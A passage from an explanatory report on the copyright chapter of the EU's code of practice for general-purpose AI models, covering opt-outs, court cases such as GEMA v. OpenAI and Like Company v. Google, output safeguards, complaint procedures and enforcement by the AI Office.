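Many training datasets come from third parties. By the third draft, the duty to check them had narrowed to making reasonable efforts to find out whether the original crawler had followed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the supplier's website or asking the supplier. Signatories did not have to examine individual works.

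The final text has no such measure. It contains a reminder that copyright law still applies to content that others scraped, "in particular with regard to rights reservations". The crawling measures apply when a signatory has someone else crawl on its behalf, but not when it acquires a dataset that already exists.

The third draft had already ruled out a work-by-work check, which companies reasonably objected to because it would be impossible for billions of pages. A company could often have met the duty that was removed in July by sending an email.

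### What the courts count as an opt-out

Many websites reserve their rights only in their terms of use, which are harder to deal with than robots.txt because ordinary sentences may or may not count as machine-readable. The leading German case on this question is between Robert Kneschke, a photographer, and LAION, a non-profit that compiled a dataset of almost six billion image links with descriptions. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's pictures from a stock-photo agency to check whether it matched its description. The agency's terms prohibited automated scraping.

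The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the separate exception for scientific research, which does not allow opt-outs. The judges added, in a remark that did not decide the case, that a reservation in ordinary language might well count as machine-readable because software can now interpret it. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed his appeal. It also applied the general exception, holding that the agency's terms were not a machine-readable opt-out given the technology of 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

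The two courts disagree less than they first appear to. If the answer depends on what software could do at the time, terms that failed in 2021 might succeed against a crawler in 2026, especially if the crawler's owner sells a model that can read contracts.

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of web portals, alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. It relies on press publishers' special right over online uses of their publications. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the publisher does not claim copyright in the articles.

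Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges refuse to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use". For completeness, he added that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

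Szpunar attaches two conditions, which Cornelißen summarises. A company must not take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and it must respect opt-outs. He accepts opt-outs made in robots.txt, including those that use Google-Extended, the name websites can list there to keep their content out of Gemini's training. He also thinks terms of use can suffice if current crawlers reliably interpret them. He refers rightsholders who want to know whether a company respected their opt-out to the training content summary. That is not much help yet, since none of the summaries that researchers assessed in August 2026 listed the websites the provider had crawled.

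The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. If the Court follows his main advice, it will not rule on training, and the question will probably return in another case. Alexander Peukert, the chapter's co-chair, would probably not mind a cautious judgment. He co-wrote the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, which warns that a rash decision could push Europe into a licensing economy dominated by multinationals without solving the problems of consent and payment.

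### One article in four places

Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation, and a signatory wants it as training data. The newspaper has not licensed it to any AI company.

On the newspaper's own site, robots.txt blocks the signatory's crawler, so the Code requires the crawler to stay away. Copyright law probably leads to the same result. On Szpunar's reading, the file is a valid opt-out, so the signatory needs a licence.

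If the site has no robots.txt file and reserves its rights only in its written terms, the crawler can fetch the article without breaking the Code, since no one has recognised written terms as an agreed protocol. Doing so is much riskier under copyright law. The Code expressly preserves the newspaper's right to opt out in any appropriate manner, and both the first Hamburg court and Szpunar think that ordinary language can be enough. Checking the terms of millions of sites is expensive and some will be ambiguous, but a company that ignores them all is relying on the Court eventually taking a narrower view.

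A copy of the article also appears on a pirate site that no court or authority has listed. The Code and the law differ most in this case. Measure 1.2 does not require a signatory to exclude the site, even if its staff know it is a pirate site. But the exception requires lawful access, and under Szpunar's test an obviously illegal source does not provide it. The company would therefore have infringed copyright while complying with Measure 1.2. If the site looked like an ordinary news portal, the company would have a better defence.

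Finally, the signatory buys a dataset that contains the article. The seller had collected the article on its own account, ignoring the newspaper's robots.txt. The Code does not require the signatory to ask how the seller obtained the text. But the signatory needs the exception or a licence for the new copies it makes when it prepares the data and trains on it. Paying the seller provides that licence only if the seller had the right to license the article. A careful buyer would ask the question from the third draft anyway and demand a warranty in the contract.

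### Training outside the EU

All four answers assume that the copying takes place in the EU, but many companies train elsewhere. Copyright is territorial, so a court normally applies the law of the country where the copying happened. Recital 106 of the AI Act nevertheless extends the copyright duty to models trained abroad, so that no company gains an advantage from weaker rules there. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity.

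The copyright policy that the Code requires covers every model a signatory places on the EU market, so the signatory's crawlers must obey robots.txt in Virginia as well as in Dublin. The AI Office can enforce the underlying duty, and the European Commission stresses that it also supervises providers that have not signed the Code. A newspaper that sues for infringement is in a weaker position than the AI Office, because a recital helps to interpret a law but does not create a right on its own. The Code warns of copyright liability only for acts "in the territory of the relevant Member State".

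The copyright rules for training depend on where it takes place. UK law permits text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the British government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out for rightsholders, but it dropped this as its preferred option after protests from the creative industries. The United States has no specific exception for training and no statutory opt-out, so courts decide case by case whether the copying is fair use.

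Szpunar devotes a separate part of his opinion to whether EU law can protect works against training abroad. This is one of the questions he considers hypothetical, so the judges can decide the case without answering it.

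## Infringing outputs, complaints and enforcement

A chatbot can reproduce a song lyric from its training data even if the company collected that data lawfully. The copyright chapter addresses this in its last two measures, which commit signatories to limiting infringing outputs (Measure 1.4) and giving rightsholders a way to complain (Measure 1.5).

### Safeguards and terms of use

Under Measure 1.4, a signatory commits to what Peukert and Castets-Renard call "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent its models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner. The signatory must also prohibit infringing uses in its terms and conditions. If the model is open source, the signatory still needs the safeguards but only has to warn users in the documentation, because a ban could conflict with the licence. Both commitments apply whether the signatory runs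 the model in its own chatbot or supplies it to another company.

The Code does not name particular safeguards. A company can remove duplicates from the training data, because a model is most likely to reproduce text that appears there many times. It can also train the model to refuse requests for full lyrics, or use a filter that compares each answer with a database of protected texts and blocks matches. A filter is the easiest to add to a finished model, but it works only on a service the company controls. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filter, so providers of open-weight models depend mostly on what they did during training.

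The final wording is stricter than the third draft in one respect and looser in another. The third draft, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, called for "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk that a model memorizes copyrighted training content", but only to the extent that the model "repeatedly" produces infringing outputs. The chairs removed "repeatedly", so the commitment now covers even a single infringing output. They also removed the reference to memorisation, so a protected text can remain in the model as long as the safeguards keep it out of the outputs. The safeguards only have to be "proportionate", which gives small companies some leeway that they lack under the crawling measures.

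### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

On 11 November 2025, four months after the Code came out, the Regional Court in Munich (Landgericht, or LG) ruled on this kind of output in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). GEMA, a German collecting society for music, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The court largely agreed with GEMA.

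GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, then for the chorus and the first two verses. They used GPT-4 and custom agents built on GPT-4o, which they described in the settings as experts on song lyrics. The chatbot did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. The answers contained recognisable parts of the lyrics of all nine songs, some mixed with invented verses. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the songs.

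OpenAI argued that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the outputs. To show how easily a user can do this, it asked the chatbot a 13-part riddle and got lines from two of the songs in reply. The judges thought the comparison helped GEMA, because GEMA's short questions had not steered the chatbot towards particular words.

They also ruled out chance, and a rough calculation shows why. The chorus of "36 Grad" has 25 words. A model that gave each correct next word a probability of 50% would produce the whole chorus about once in 33 million attempts (0.5²⁵), while one that gave each word 99% would succeed in about 78% of attempts (0.99²⁵). A long word-for-word match is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised the text.

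The court held that the memorised lyrics are themselves copies. EU law defines reproduction broadly, and the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song in altered form. GEMA did not have to show where in the model's parameters a lyric was stored. The text-and-data-mining exception did not apply, because it covers the copies a company makes to prepare an analysis, and a lyric that stays in the finished model serves no further analysis. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. That reading is much narrower than Advocate General Szpunar's view that the exception generally permits training.

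The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs rather than the user, because OpenAI had chosen the data and trained the model, and the prompts were simple. A user who provokes an output with elaborate prompts might be responsible instead. For "Männer", four lines totalling 15 words were enough for infringement.

The court prohibited further copying of the lyrics and ordered OpenAI to disclose the extent of the use and the revenue from it. OpenAI must also pay damages, but the amount has yet to be determined. The judges refused OpenAI a six-month transition period because it had known about the infringements since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months. GEMA lost only its claim that the chatbot had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

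A signatory can comply with Measure 1.4 and still infringe copyright under the Munich judgment. A perfect output filter would satisfy the measure, but the lyrics would still be in the model, which the Munich court treats as an infringement in itself. Bird & Bird expects in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* that complying with the judgment may require filters, licences and retraining. A signatory whose filter occasionally fails may also have adopted "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards, but a court can treat every recognisable lyric that gets through as an infringement.

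Legal scholars disagree about whether a model can be a copy of a work, as *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) describes. Cooper and Grimmelmann think it can if someone can reconstruct a substantial part of the work from it almost exactly. Bracha objects that this focuses on the physical side of copying, while copyright protects expression. This objection is much more persuasive when the text never leaves the model than when it appears on a user's screen.

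OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to Hitz (2026) in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich and notes that both sides had suggested asking the EU Court of Justice to interpret the law. The Regional Court declined, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that its judges pointed to *Like Company v. Google*, which was already before the EU court. If the EU court follows Szpunar's advice and leaves the questions about training unanswered, the OpenAI appeal could be the next chance to ask them.

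On 31 July 2026, the Munich court went further in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. It prohibited Suno from copying several musical works to train its model, even in the United States (LG München I, 2026). The judges applied US law to that training and spent 30 pages on fair use, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). They again treated memorisation as copying, contradicting an English court's decision in Getty Images v Stability AI.

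### A songwriter's three options

Suppose a songwriter in Cologne asks a signatory's chatbot for one of her songs, with web search off, and gets the chorus and a verse.

A rightsholder can first complain to the provider. Measure 1.5 requires signatories to have a contact point for rightsholders and a way to submit complaints electronically, and to make both easy to find. The second draft would have let rightsholders complain that a provider had trained on their work without permission. According to Slaughter and May, the third draft limited complaints to breaches of the copyright chapter, and the final text keeps that limit. Rightsholders therefore have to argue that the provider's safeguards are inadequate, without being able to inspect them, or that its crawler ignored their robots.txt file.

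The signatory promises to act on her complaint diligently and "within a reasonable time". The Code sets no fixed deadline for this, whereas downstream providers can normally expect requested information within 14 days. The signatory can disregard a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or that repeats one it has already answered. She should therefore send the prompts, the answers, the date, the model's name and her original lyrics, or have her collecting society do it. The best realistic result is that the company blocks her song. Measure 1.5 gives her no right to payment or to an independent decision. But complaining costs little and doesn't affect her legal claims, and she can later use the letter to prove that the company knew about the problem, as GEMA did with its warning letter.

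She can also use the complaint tool that the AI Office launched around the time it gained its enforcement powers. This could help even if the provider never signed the Code. The AI Office can fine the provider and demand documents that she would never see. However, recital 108 of the AI Act says that the AI Office should not assess training data work by work for copyright compliance. Her complaint could be evidence of a weak copyright policy, and a hundred similar complaints from a collecting society would be better evidence. The AI Office cannot decide whether the provider infringed her copyright or award her damages, and she would not receive any of the fine.

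Only a court can give her an enforceable ban, information about the company's revenue from her song, and damages. Under the Munich judgment, screenshots of simple prompts can prove memorisation if the company admits that it trained on the song, and an expert can look for statistical signs if it doesn't. On the court's reasoning, whether she had opted out does not matter, because the exception does not cover memorised copies.

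Suing is slow and expensive, though, and other courts do not have to follow the Munich court's ruling. GEMA sent its warning letter in November 2024 and was still in court two years later. It also had resources that she lacks, and had signed agreements with the lyricists so that it could sue over AI uses. Her best chance is probably to have her collecting society bring the case. The society's involvement matters even more if the company trained its model in the United States. The Freelance reports that the Munich court derived its power to rule on Suno's American training from German law on collecting societies.

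### What signing does

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate, so providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. In its questions and answers, the European Commission (2025) says that its enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. It also said that a company that had not implemented everything immediately after signing would not necessarily have broken its commitments, and that the AI Office would assume good faith.

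Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies. Under Article 53(4) of the Act, providers can rely on a code until a harmonised European standard exists, but only such a standard creates a presumption of conformity. A signatory may also implement a measure badly or comply only formally, so the AI Office needs to be able to check what signatories actually do. Signing also provides no defence against a copyright claim.

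A provider that doesn't sign can choose its own measures, but it has to report them to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. The Code therefore serves as a reference point even for companies that reject it. Those companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the European Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version. Signatories can therefore decline new obligations, which could make the output and complaint measures difficult to tighten later.

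### Who signed and who refused

Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reports the first group of signatories, which included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21:

| Chapters signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Domyn, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
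| Safety and security only | xAI |

The list does not include a reason for the lower number. All the companies that Kroet names from the first group are still on it, so the departures were probably smaller firms. Some may have withdrawn after concluding that they did not provide a general-purpose model, but this is a guess. The large companies missing from the list matter more for rightsholders. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

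Meta objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty for model developers and goes far beyond the AI Act. According to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI called the non-safety requirements of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta's point about scope has some basis in the copyright chapter. Article 53(1)(c) mentions a policy and opt-outs, but not output filters or complaint procedures. But the policy must aim at compliance with all of EU copyright law, and one that ignored infringing outputs would be hard to defend after the Munich judgment. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, since refusing to sign leaves it to work out what the AI Office will accept, although refusing does spare it a public commitment that rightsholders could hold against it.

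### Enforcement so far

The signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to ensure that companies apply the Code consistently. It discussed copyright on 13 March and 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the July meeting covered what companies must publish about their crawlers and how they notify rightsholders of changes. These commitments are comparatively easy to check from outside. An agreed standard for output safeguards would be more useful to someone like the songwriter, but harder to reach.

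The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

Both models in the GEMA case were on the market before August 2025, so the AI Office cannot enforce the copyright duty for them until August 2027, almost two years after the Munich ruling.

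On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggested. Mätzler infers that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties.

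The AI Office does not seem to have published its questions on copyright or announced a fine since then, so it is still unclear whether the Office will test a company's output safeguards itself or accept a description of them.

### Parliament's demand for a list of works

The European Parliament had already concluded that the existing rules were insufficient. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, prepared by the German conservative Axel Voss, it called for full enforcement, more transparency and fair pay for rightsholders. It also wanted providers to list each protected work they had used.

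Such a list would help most where a model never reproduces a work. The songwriter has the chatbot's answers as evidence, but a colleague whose songs influenced the model without appearing in any output may never find out that the company used them. But a provider that trains on billions of web pages often does not know which works they contain or who owns them, so even an honest list would have gaps.

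The resolution is not binding. In its written reply, the European Commission pointed to the training content summary and to its recommendation that providers voluntarily answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains. It did not promise an itemised list, but it will "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement.

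The reply is more specific about outputs. The Commission plans to study how technology can prevent, detect and remove infringing AI-generated content, and to use the results to help implement Measure 1.4. It is also preparing to review the 2019 copyright directive, including the text-and-data-mining exception, and will look at ways to make licensing easier and to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement. The reply gives no date for any new proposal.
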